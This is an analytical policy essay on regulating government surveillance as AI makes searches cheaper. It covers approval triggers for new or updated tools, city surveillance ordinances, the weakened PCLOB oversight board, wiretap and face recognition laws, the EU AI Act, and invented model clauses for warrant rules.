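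| New purpose | Function creep, such as using traffic cameras for immigration enforcement | The same purpose, pursued far more thoroughly |
| Larger scale | A jump in the number of searches or people covered | A tool that reveals more about the same people |

A trigger based on scale should specify a number. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search location data from American phones. Just Security suggests a law requiring the agency to tell Congress immediately if the rate "increases significantly". An agency could argue for years about what that phrase means, so the law should instead use a threshold such as "more than five searches in a year". The trigger should also count the people each search covers, since a single search with a language model could cover everyone in the database.

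Lawmakers must also decide who gives the approval. A city council can vote on each tool, but Congress would have to pass a statute each time, because *Chadha* prevents it from giving the decision to one chamber or a committee. A federal trigger therefore works better if a court or regulator gives the approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) could do this for Section 702, but Congress would have to give a court that role for Executive Order 12333.

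The approver also needs a test to apply and enough information to apply it. Under the model ordinance in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, a council may approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, its use policy will safeguard civil rights, and no alternative with a lower cost or less impact on rights would work as well. The council must also find that the tool's use won't be discriminatory. Sales material doesn't give a council enough information to make these judgments, so the agency should have to report how many people the tool will cover, its error rate, and how long a typical search takes with and without it.

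Finally, the drafter has to say what happens if the approver doesn't respond. In Berkeley, California, a police review commission has 30 days to respond to a proposed surveillance policy. According to the city's code, the city manager can proceed even if the commission objects or does nothing, though the council must still approve the policy. A trigger is much stronger if the tool stays off until the approver agrees to its use.

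The approval requirement needs an exception for emergencies. San Francisco's ordinance lets officials use an unapproved tool when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, but they must stop within seven days and report the use within 60 days. The pending Government Surveillance Reform Act would give officials 14 days to justify an emergency search of Section 702 data, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026).

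### How city ordinances have performed

Several American cities require council approval before a department acquires surveillance technology, and the requirement is still spreading. Austin's council passed such an ordinance 10–0 in April 2026, according to the council tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

San Francisco adopted its ordinance in June 2019. The best evidence on compliance comes from an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). By August 2024 the city had approved 53 use policies, which set out how a department may use a tool and its data. But 31 tools that departments already had in 2019 still lacked one, including 22 police tools. Departments should have proposed those policies by the end of 2019. The ordinance lets them keep using an old tool until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature,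 votes on its policy, so a department that never proposes one can keep using the tool indefinitely. A campaign group, Secure Justice, sued over the missing policies in July 2024.

The law itself also has gaps. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt a tool by certifying that the rules would obstruct their work, and together they have exempted 48 tools, including face recognition software. In March 2024 voters also loosened the rules for the police, who can now try a new tool for a year before proposing a policy, then keep using it until the Board decides. The chief of police can authorise new public cameras without anyone else's approval.

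The auditors mention no case in which the Board refused a policy. The votes may still have mattered, because departments may avoid proposing tools they expect the Board to reject, and supervisors can demand changes before they approve. But the reports departments file after approval give supervisors little reason to reconsider. The auditors checked reports on 12 tools. All had arrived on time, but some contained almost nothing. The Fire Department's report on its drones said only that "the technology has been used according to policy".

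San Diego passed its law in 2022 after a controversy over undisclosed use of streetlight cameras, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A Privacy Advisory Board reviews each proposal before the council votes. In 2023 the board recommended against a police plan to put cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, but the council approved it. The review still forced the police to defend the plan in public, which they didn't have to do for the earlier cameras.

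San Jose sorts proposals by risk. Its privacy office can approve a low-risk use, such as anonymous counting, with little review, while a high-risk use needs public meetings and goes to the council. San Francisco puts a device that counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition. It assigned one full-time employee to this process, while San Jose's privacy team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

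San Jose's reports also contain figures that show when a tool changes. About a third of the alerts from its gunshot detectors were false between late February and early July 2023, compared with about 6% for the rest of the year. The San Francisco Controller's Office does not explain the improvement, but anyone reading the figures would know to ask about it. San Francisco's police reported only the number of alerts, so a similar change there would have gone unnoticed.

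### Outside advisers and impact assessments

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the FISC to appoint an outside adviser, known as an amicus curiae, when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds this inappropriate. The adviser can argue against the government, which otherwise has no opponent. The Act also requires the government to review significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as it can.

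Publication revealed that the FISC had approved automated processing, but publication comes after the decision and can be slow, as with the March 2026 opinion on filtering tools. The larger weakness is that these duties apply only when a new legal question arises. If the NSA replaces an approved system with a far better one that does the same job, the agency can say that the change raises no new question, and the court may never hear of it.

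Privacy impact assessments apply to the technology itself. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a federal agency must assess privacy risks before it buys or develops a system that handles identifiable information, and must publish the assessment where practicable. The Act exempts national security systems. The agency also conducts the assessment itself and can decide that an old one covers a new tool, as ICE's privacy office did with the face recognition app for local police.

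European Union law gives an outside regulator a role. Under the 2016 directive on police data, a force must assess any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, particularly if it uses new technology. If the risk remains high, the force must consult the data protection regulator before starting. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has six weeks to give written advice, plus another month in complex cases. Judges can also review the assessment. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found the South Wales force's assessment deficient under the British version of this rule because the force had wrongly assumed that the cameras complied with the right to private life.

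The main American rules on government AI are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which replaced a Biden-era one. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and assess these systems before use and monitor them afterward, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The memorandum excludes national security systems, which Memorandum 11 has covered since June 2026. Neither set of rules requires approval from outside the executive branch before an agency uses a new tool.

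### When the tool changes by update

Most of these rules take effect when an agency buys something. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *TRUST Ordinances Compliance Guide* (2026) describes a process that evaluates technology "before it is procured" and then checks that departments follow the use policy. But a company can add a feature to software that a city already has, which leaves the city no purchase to review. A policy that lets officers "search recorded video" may already permit the new feature, in which case the existing wording gives officers more power without anyone approving the change.

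Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for agencies that use AI to regulate or to decide cases, such as disability benefit claims. An update is material if it substantially changes how many claims the system approves, which evidence it relies on or how it treats different groups. A change in the model's basic design can also count. The agency would run the old and new versions on the same test cases and check whether the results differ by more than a threshold set in advance. It would also log every change, including minor ones.

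For most material updates, Caputo would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected effect, without going through the full rulemaking process. That suits a benefits office, because claimants receive a decision and can appeal. People whose faces or messages a system searches are usually told nothing, so notice of an update is less useful to them, and the agency should get approval before using the updated tool. Surveillance also needs a different measure because it has no approval rate. An inspector can instead count how many people the system finds and how much work each search takes.

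The following invented clause applies this to a city's cameras.

> **Section 12. New functions.** (a) Officers may use only the functions of the camera system the Council has approved by name. (b) A function is a kind of search or result, such as finding a car by its number plate. It is new if the Council has not approved it, whether it comes from a purchase, an update, a changed setting or a link to another system. (c) Before using an update, the Police shall run the test in the Schedule and send the Auditor the results. If an officer can find at least twice as many test subjects in an hour as when the Council last approved the function, the function counts as new. (d) The Police shall keep a new function switched off, including any background analysis, until the Council approves it. They may meanwhile use the version the Council last approved. (e) The Police may install security repairs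 at once.

Suppose the city has 300 cameras and keeps recordings for 30 days. That is 216,000 hours of video, which would take one officer about 120 years to watch. The council has approved playback and number-plate search. The supplier then updates the software, adding a box where officers can type "man in a green coat with a red rucksack". Under clause (b), this is a new function even though the city bought nothing, so officers can't use it yet.

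The police then run the test. Volunteers have walked past the cameras in known clothes, and an officer has to find them from written descriptions. The officer finds two an hour using playback and 60 an hour using the new search, but the search also returns many strangers in similar clothes. The council now knows what the police would gain and how many uninvolved people they would look at. It might approve the function for serious crimes only, require officers to record a reason for each search, and forbid descriptions such as "woman in a headscarf", which would select people by religion.

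Clause (c) covers later improvements to the same function. Suppose three more updates raise the officer's rate to 80, 100 and then 125 people an hour. None of them doubles the previous version's rate, but the third more than doubles the 60 that the council approved, so the function goes back for a vote.

Without the words "in the background" in clause (d), the software could label everyone's clothes from the first day, and the police would have a month of searchable history as soon as the council approved the function. To support clause (d), the contract also has to require the supplier to deliver new functions switched off and keep the old version available. Suppliers that run one version for all their customers may refuse or charge more. Federal agencies have a better starting point, because Memorandum 11 already forbids suppliers from making material changes to military AI systems without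 the government's approval. Congress could require agencies to notify an outside approver whenever a supplier asks for that approval.

### Delay, overload and routine approval

San Francisco's Board adopted its first use policy two years after the ordinance passed. A delay like that can leave police without a tool that would have solved serious crimes, and an emergency exception doesn't help with a murder that happened last month. Delay can also reduce public support for the law. The auditors describe the 2024 exemptions as an attempt to reduce the police's administrative burden, so a process that treated every tool alike may have helped persuade voters to exempt some of the most intrusive ones. A deadline for the approver would reduce the delay. If the council missed it, the proposal could automatically go to a vote at the next meeting, and the tool would stay off in the meantime.

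Overload is a bigger problem for updates than for purchases. San Francisco has about 84 tools with approved or overdue policies. If each were updated every three months, the one employee who reviews them would have 336 updates a year, more than one every working day. Clause (c) therefore sets a threshold. Most updates would produce only a test result and a log entry, and the few that crossed the threshold would go to the council.

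Even with a threshold, approvers may agree to everything. Caputo describes a similar problem in which officials who check an AI system's recommendations tend to accept them. He suggests auditing how quickly they approve and how often they disagree. An overseer could publish the same figures for a council or court, along with how often that body added conditions. If it approves every request unchanged within a day, it probably isn't reading them.

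### When the watchdog loses its members

An approver can also lose its ability to act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews classified counterterrorism programmes, normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. In early 2025 President Trump removed Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board can't open or close projects without a quorum, but staff can continue work it has already approved.

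Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that their removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. The case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members. Their position became harder to defend in June, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of some independent agencies from dismissal.

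The board still publishes reports. In April 2026 its staff issued one that largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely. A lawyer at the ACLU said the report "should not be taken seriously", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a staff report that criticises how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, so ARI slightly overstates the problem when it describes the board as "gutted" and unable to issue new critical reports. But the critical report belonged to an existing project, and the board could not open a new investigation if the NSA connected a new model to its data.

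If a trigger relied on this board and treated its silence as approval, every new tool would go ahead unexamined. If the trigger treated silence as refusal, a president could block useful tools by leaving seats empty, or fill the seats with people who approve everything. Naming a substitute would help. For example, if the board lacked a quorum for 60 days, its pending decisions could pass to the FISC, whose judges the president can't dismiss.

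### Using AI to oversee AI

AI can also help overseers work faster. Caputo calls it an "attention multiplier" for Congress, whose staff could use a model to ask questions about a long agency record, find the assumptions behind a conclusion, or notice that an agency has started to read an old term in a new way. Overseers could also use a model to review update logs. If each of San Francisco's 336 hypothetical updates came with 50,000 tokens of documents, GPT-6 Luna could read a year's worth for less than $2 and pick out the ones a person should review.

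This is a good answer to overload, as long as the overseer chooses the model and can see the underlying records. Caputo warns that an agency could design a tool that explains its own proposals favourably. An agency can also use AI to write longer and more persuasive filings. A model that reads only those filings won't detect a function the agency left out of them, so the overseer also needs the system's search logs and the power to run its own tests.

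Faster reading also cannot replace missing members or legal powers. PCLOB, the oversight board, reported in its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it used no AI of the kind covered by the federal rules and did not expect to, but would reconsider once it had a quorum.

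## Warrants and limits written for one technology

A technology-specific warrant makes officials apply to a judge each time they use a tool, not just before they adopt it, and sets conditions that fit the technique. Each use then requires an application and some of a judge's time, which restores part of the work that better tools have removed.

### The Wiretap Act

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, the year after *Katz*. Before signing a wiretap order, a judge must find probable cause that somebody is committing a crime on the Act's list and that the tap will pick up communications about it. The judge must also find that "normal investigative procedures have been tried and have failed", or that they would probably fail or be too dangerous (GovInfo). An ordinary search warrant has no such condition. The Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits* requires prosecutors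 to discuss the other methods in detail. Defendants can later contest the prosecutors' account, as they did over five wiretaps in *United States v. Castillo-Garcia* (1996) in the federal trial court in Colorado.

A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it. Agents must try to avoid recording conversations unrelated to the case, and the people named in the order normally learn of the tap after it ends.

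Unusually, some of these conditions will probably become harder to meet as AI improves. If software can trace a suspect's route through hours of camera footage, agents will have more trouble showing that ordinary methods have failed. The Act also lets agents record whole conversations in a foreign language and discard the irrelevant parts later, but only if no translator is reasonably available, and a court could decide that a translation model counts as a translator.

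Congress also required a public count of wiretaps each year. Federal judges authorised 873 in 2025 and state judges 862, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The total was 24% lower than in 2024. About half the applications concerned drugs. Judges granted 1,242 extensions, and one federal wiretap in California ran for 330 days. The government had about 200 times as many Section 702 targets that year as there were authorised wiretaps. No judge approves each Section 702 target. The comparison is rough because one wiretap can pick up many people, but the numbers are clearly much smaller where a judge must approve each case.

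The Washington Times (2016) reported that judges approved all 4,148 wiretaps that police and prosecutors requested in 2015, so refusals do not explain the small numbers. Prosecutors may bring only strong cases, or judges may be too trusting; we can't tell which from the count. Either way, the work of applying for a wiretap and monitoring the calls seems to restrain police more than the risk of refusal. A model can do much of that work, so the Act's protection could weaken unless judges become more willing to refuse requests.

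### Whether a law should name the technology

The 1968 Act covered telephone calls and spoken conversations. Congress added email and other electronic messages in 1986, but silent video is still outside the Act. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), the FBI hid cameras in apartments where it suspected a Puerto Rican separatist group of making bombs. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to the video, but used several of the Act's conditions, including that other methods had failed, to decide whether the warrant was constitutional.

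Many drafters try to avoid such gaps with technology-neutral law, which describes an act or result without naming the tools. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argued that naming the technology forces the legislature to reconsider the law when the technology changes. A law that names its technology has something like a sunset clause with no date, because it applies to less as people move to new tools.

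A law written for one technology can force legislators to vote again when technology changes, as happened with the rules on pen registers, which record whom a person calls. A 1986 statute defined a pen register as a device that records the numbers dialled on a telephone line. That definition fitted the internet badly, so the government asked Congress to broaden it, and in 2001 the PATRIOT Act added "routing, addressing, or signaling information". Having to vote again did not make Congress review the law carefully, since it passed the Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The new wording is not tied to one technology, so it can cover later kinds of network without another vote.

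Defenders of neutral drafting answer that laws that name a technology go out of date and leave people unprotected. Their best example is the Stored Communications Act, also from 1986. It required a warrant for emails that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but let the government get older ones with a subpoena or a court order that required less than probable cause. At the time, storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Then providers began to offer cheap storage and people kept their old mail there, so the 180-day rule let the government get years of private email without a warrant.

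In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court that covers four states, held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by obtaining about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. It also held that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed this, but it still admitted the emails because investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. Google, Microsoft and other large providers then began to insist on warrants for message contents nationwide. The House voted 419–0 in 2016 to require a warrant by statute, but the Senate never passed the bill. The 180-day rule is still in the Act after forty years, and the protection of most people's old emails depends partly on the policies of the companies that hold them.

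The two examples lead to different conclusions because different groups had to go back to Congress. When a narrow definition limits a power, officials have to ask for more, and they have lawyers and a recent crime to cite. The public has to ask when the definition limits a protection, and can wait decades even if the House is unanimous. Ohm's argument is therefore strong for grants of power but weak for safeguards. A drafter can name the tool in a clause that grants a power ("officers may compare a still photograph with licence photographs") and describe the result in a clause that prohibits ("no officer may identify a person from an image by any other automated means").

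### Three state laws on face recognition

*Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts fifteen American states that had limited police use of face recognition by the end of 2024. The laws differ greatly in strength. The table compares the laws of Montana (*Use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement*, Montana Legislature, 2023), Massachusetts (*Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions*, Massachusetts Legislature) and Maryland (*Criminal Procedure*, Maryland General Assembly, 2024).

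| | Montana | Massachusetts | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Warrant, with probable cause that the person in the image committed, suffered or witnessed the crime | Court order, if specific facts show that the result would be "relevant and material" to an investigation or reduce a serious risk of harm | No court approval |
| Offences | Serious crimes | Any crime | Listed crimes, including violence, trafficking, stalking and weapons offences |
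| Exceptions | Threat to a person, with a warrant within 24 hours; an easier court order for missing or dead people | Emergencies and dead people, without an order | Missing, dead or incapacitated people |
| Live scanning | Banned if continuous | No separate rule in this section | Banned in criminal investigations |

Laperruque argues that a warrant rarely hinders proper police work, because a picture of someone committing a crime supplies probable cause. A judge would have no such reason to let police identify everyone at a protest. He worries that Montana's inclusion of witnesses could let police use one assault in a crowd as a pretext to identify dozens of people who stood nearby. But if every picture of a serious crime is enough for a warrant, as his argument implies, the number of warrants can rise with the number of cameras.

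Maryland relies on its list of offences instead. The list names specific offences but also includes any crime that presents "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security", which could cover many crimes. Lists also tend to grow. In February 2026 a delegate proposed letting police use the technology on images from cameras outside homes to investigate burglary, trespass and even "wanton entry on cultivated land" (Maryland General Assembly, *Law Enforcement*, 2026). Maryland has stronger rules for what happens after a search. A trained person must verify each result, prosecutors must tell defendants about the search, and police must publish the number of searches each year.

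The Massachusetts law shows how much depends on definitions. Its definitions exclude "the use of search terms to sort images in a database". That exclusion probably seemed harmless when search terms matched labels that a clerk had typed. A model can now search for a "man with a scar over his left eye" and find him from the picture alone, and police could argue that they had only sorted images. The law also requires an order only for attempts to identify an unknown person by comparing their image with still pictures of known people, so police need no order under it to look for a known person in recorded video.

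This gap appeared soon after the law took effect in July 2021. The state police received one request that relied on a court order, and according to EOPSS, the state's public safety office, it fell outside the definition because police already knew whose face they were submitting. EOPSS had also received none of the quarterly reports that the law requires from police. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), a bill, would replace the section.

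A limit can also expire. California's ban on combining face recognition with police body cameras ended in January 2023, and two years later the state had not replaced it. A sunset clause on a safeguard works against the public because police gain the power it withheld if legislators do nothing.

### Maryland's rules on genetic genealogy

In genetic genealogy, investigators upload DNA from a crime scene to a database that people use to trace their ancestors. The database returns distant cousins of the unknown suspect, and a genealogist uses public records to build the cousins' family trees until they lead to a likely suspect. Police identified the Golden State Killer in California this way in 2018. Building the trees takes skilled people a long time, which limits how often police can use the method, but software could reduce that work.

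Maryland passed a law in 2021 on police searches of consumer DNA databases. Biometric Update's *Curbs on biometric DNA searches by cops not a trend yet* reported that police need a judge's approval and may use the technique only for serious crimes such as murder, and that the DNA service must tell its members that police may search their data. Investigators must first have searched the official criminal DNA databases without success and followed up reasonable leads. Like the wiretap rule about trying other methods first, this keeps the technique as a last resort even if it becomes cheap. Maryland's face recognition law has no such requirement, so police there can start with a face search.

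### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates live identification from searches of recordings. It bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as face recognition on a crowd, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

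Even then, the country must have a national law that allows the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025.

The rules for recordings are looser. Police must request approval from a court or administrative authority within 48 hours of starting a search, and they may not run untargeted searches. But they need no approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This exemption covers the most common search, for a face from a shop camera, which would require a warrant in Montana. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National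 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The distinction between live and recorded video made sense when searching recordings was slow. The Act counts "limited short delays" as live, which stops police from waiting thirty seconds to escape the stricter rule, but it doesn't say how long such a delay can be. Someone who searches yesterday's recording of a whole city can also learn more than someone who watches one street now. A drafter could instead base the stricter rule on how many people's faces a search compares.

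### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would bar officials from reading the messages of Americans, or of foreigners in the United States, that turn up in a "covered query" of Section 702 data, unless a warrant or surveillance order already covers the person. A query is covered if it uses a term associated with such a person or if a significant purpose is to retrieve information about one. Four senators from both parties introduced the bill in March 2026, with a matching one in the House.

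The bill has four exceptions. Officials could read the messages under an existing warrant or order, with the person's consent, to prevent an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to defend against a cyberattack. In the last two cases, they would have to explain themselves to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) and Congress within 14 days.

Other provisions address gaps that matter for AI. The bill would apply the same warrant rule to foreign intelligence that agencies collect outside the surveillance statute, including messages they intercept abroad under Executive Order 12333. It would also require the government to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects under Section 702.

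The bill does little about AI. The only mention of it in the summary by Senator Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, concerns people's own use. Police would need a warrant to demand what somebody asked "AI assistants like Alexa and Siri". The closest the bill comes to a rule on agencies' use of AI is its new definition of a query, which covers searches "through manual or automated means" and searches of a subset of the data, however the agency created it. The wording on subsets could bring some filtering tools under the query rules. Agencies would also have to attribute each automated search to the employee who caused it, which would help an auditor trace an AI agent's searches.

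One provision of the bill might work less well as models improve. It would make agencies destroy most information about Americans within five years, with exceptions for lawsuits and investigations. No official could extend the period just by writing that the information served a foreign intelligence need. But the provision doesn't cover messages that have been evaluated and found to contain foreign intelligence. If a model's evaluation counts, an agency could have the model apply that label loosely and keep far more messages. The bill should say that only a person can make that finding.

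The main objections to the warrant concern speed and evidence. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told senators in 2023 that a warrant requirement would in practice be a ban, because agents often lack probable cause early in an inquiry and, when they have it, getting the order takes too long. For example, an agent might find an American's phone number in a foreign terrorist's contacts. The American could be a plotter, a victim or someone uninvolved, and a search could help show which. The government also says that it collected the messages lawfully, so looking at them again needs no separate permission. In November 2026 intelligence officials added that delay in restoring Section 702 would put lives at risk, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

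The argument about speed is the weaker one. The bill lets agents run the search and see metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, and requires a warrant only to read protected content. If agents had sought to read protected content in one in twenty of the FBI's 7,413 reported searches in 2025, the FBI would have needed about 370 orders, fewer than half the number of federal wiretaps. The bill also has an exception for emergencies, and AI could draft the applications. The argument about evidence is harder to answer, because drafting applications faster doesn't give agents probable cause. Supporters of the bill have to accept that agents would sometimes leave a useful message unread.

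The House has twice passed a similar warrant requirement, according to the Brennan Center, and in 2024 an amendment to add one failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The current bill has been in committee since its Senate sponsors introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026) and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. Congress would also have to revive Section 702, the law the bill amends, because it lapsed after the sponsors wrote the bill. A smaller Senate bill from April, also in committee, would require a report on AI and access to raw surveillance data (The Lobby News, *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

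### A warrant for models that match on meaning

The bill's warrant requirement would apply to an analyst who types an American's name. It would also apply to one who asks a model "what does the mayor of Denver think about the treaty?", because the question is plainly about a person in the United States.

It would probably not cover the earlier example, "Who is organising the protest?" The question contains no term associated with an American. If the analyst is looking for foreign organisers, retrieving information about Americans isn't a significant purpose either. The analyst could then read the American's message about banners without a warrant. An analyst who did want information about Americans could describe the purpose as foreign, and an auditor would have trouble proving otherwise.

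The warrant rule is even harder to apply to a model that works without being asked a question, such as one that reads messages on arrival and alerts an analyst whenever a message suggests sanctions evasion. The standing instruction may count as a "term", and the alert as retrieval. But under the FISC's reading of "query", everything the model does before the alert is only processing, so the warrant rule would not apply to that work.

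A drafter could solve much of this by making the rule depend on whose message the system returns instead of what the analyst typed. The following clause is an invented example.

> **Section 15. Selected messages.** (a) Software selects a message when it retrieves, ranks, labels, summarises or flags it for an officer, whether in response to a name, a question or a standing instruction. (b) No officer may see a selected message to or from a protected person, or anything software has derived from its content, unless a court order covers that person. (c) Clause (b) does not apply if the officer selected messages only by the name, number or address of one authorised foreign target. (d) The software shall withhold protected messages and show the officer only how many it has withheld. (e) An application for an order may not rely on a withheld message. (f) If a withheld message indicates an imminent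 threat to life, the software shall send it to a duty officer, who shall report it to the court within 14 days.

Suppose the question about the protest selects 50 messages, four of them to or from Americans. The analyst reads 46 and learns that four more exist. If a tip from elsewhere later gives probable cause against one of those Americans, a judge can authorize access to that person's messages. Clause (c) lets analysts go on reading a foreign target's conversations, including those with Americans, as they do now. Without the word "one," an analyst could enter all 350,000 targets at once and search everything.

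Without clause (e), a model could read an American's messages, find something suspicious and supply the probable cause for reading them. The government could then produce applications as fast as the model could read. The clause's serious drawback is that a message revealing an American's slow-moving plot would stay sealed until other evidence appeared. If a legislature were unwilling to accept this, it could let the software send such messages directly to a judge, but only for a short list of crimes and up to a fixed number a year.

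The software also has to identify who is protected. The targeting rule lets agencies presume that someone of unknown nationality is foreign. For the people whom targets talk to, the clause would have to reverse that presumption, or Americans whose nationality nobody had checked would lose its protection. Inspectors would have to test how often the software misidentified who was protected.

### What a warrant leaves uncontrolled

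A warrant rule governs purchased data only if its text covers purchases. In 2025 Montana became the first state to close this gap for its own agencies, according to EFF. *Governmental entities may not purchase data* (Montana Legislature, 2025) bars them from buying precise location data, the contents of messages and several other kinds of sensitive data without a search warrant or a court-issued subpoena. The federal reform bill would require a warrant to obtain location data "whether through compulsion or other means". It would also ban most purchases of personal data by federal police and restrict intelligence agencies' acquisition of datasets about Americans. Both provisions have an exception for datasets from which the agency can't reasonably separate out protected people's data. Brokers usually sell data in bulk, so agencies could end up making most of their purchases under that exception.

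Warrants also do not limit the total number of searches. Each one restricts one search, so a legislature that wants fewer searches has to cap the number. A single warrant can affect many people. In Montana, a judge asks whether there is probable cause about the person in the picture, but the software may compare that picture with every face in the database to find a match. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* covered anyone who had been near the credit union. A statute could require each application to state how many people's records the search will examine, and require the yearly total to be published beside the number of warrants. Prosecutors already have to report roughly how many people each wiretap intercepted.

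Finally, a warrant requirement helps only in the cases it covers. Montana's rules don't bind an immigration officer using a face recognition app in Billings, because states generally can't regulate federal agents. Massachusetts lets police accept evidence from someone else's face recognition system if no public official knowingly asked for it or helped to get it, so a shop that scans its customers can volunteer a name to police. And a warrant requirement for Americans' messages leaves out almost everyone under Section 702 surveillance. Agencies could still have a model read and search the messages of foreigners abroad without a judge's approval for each person.
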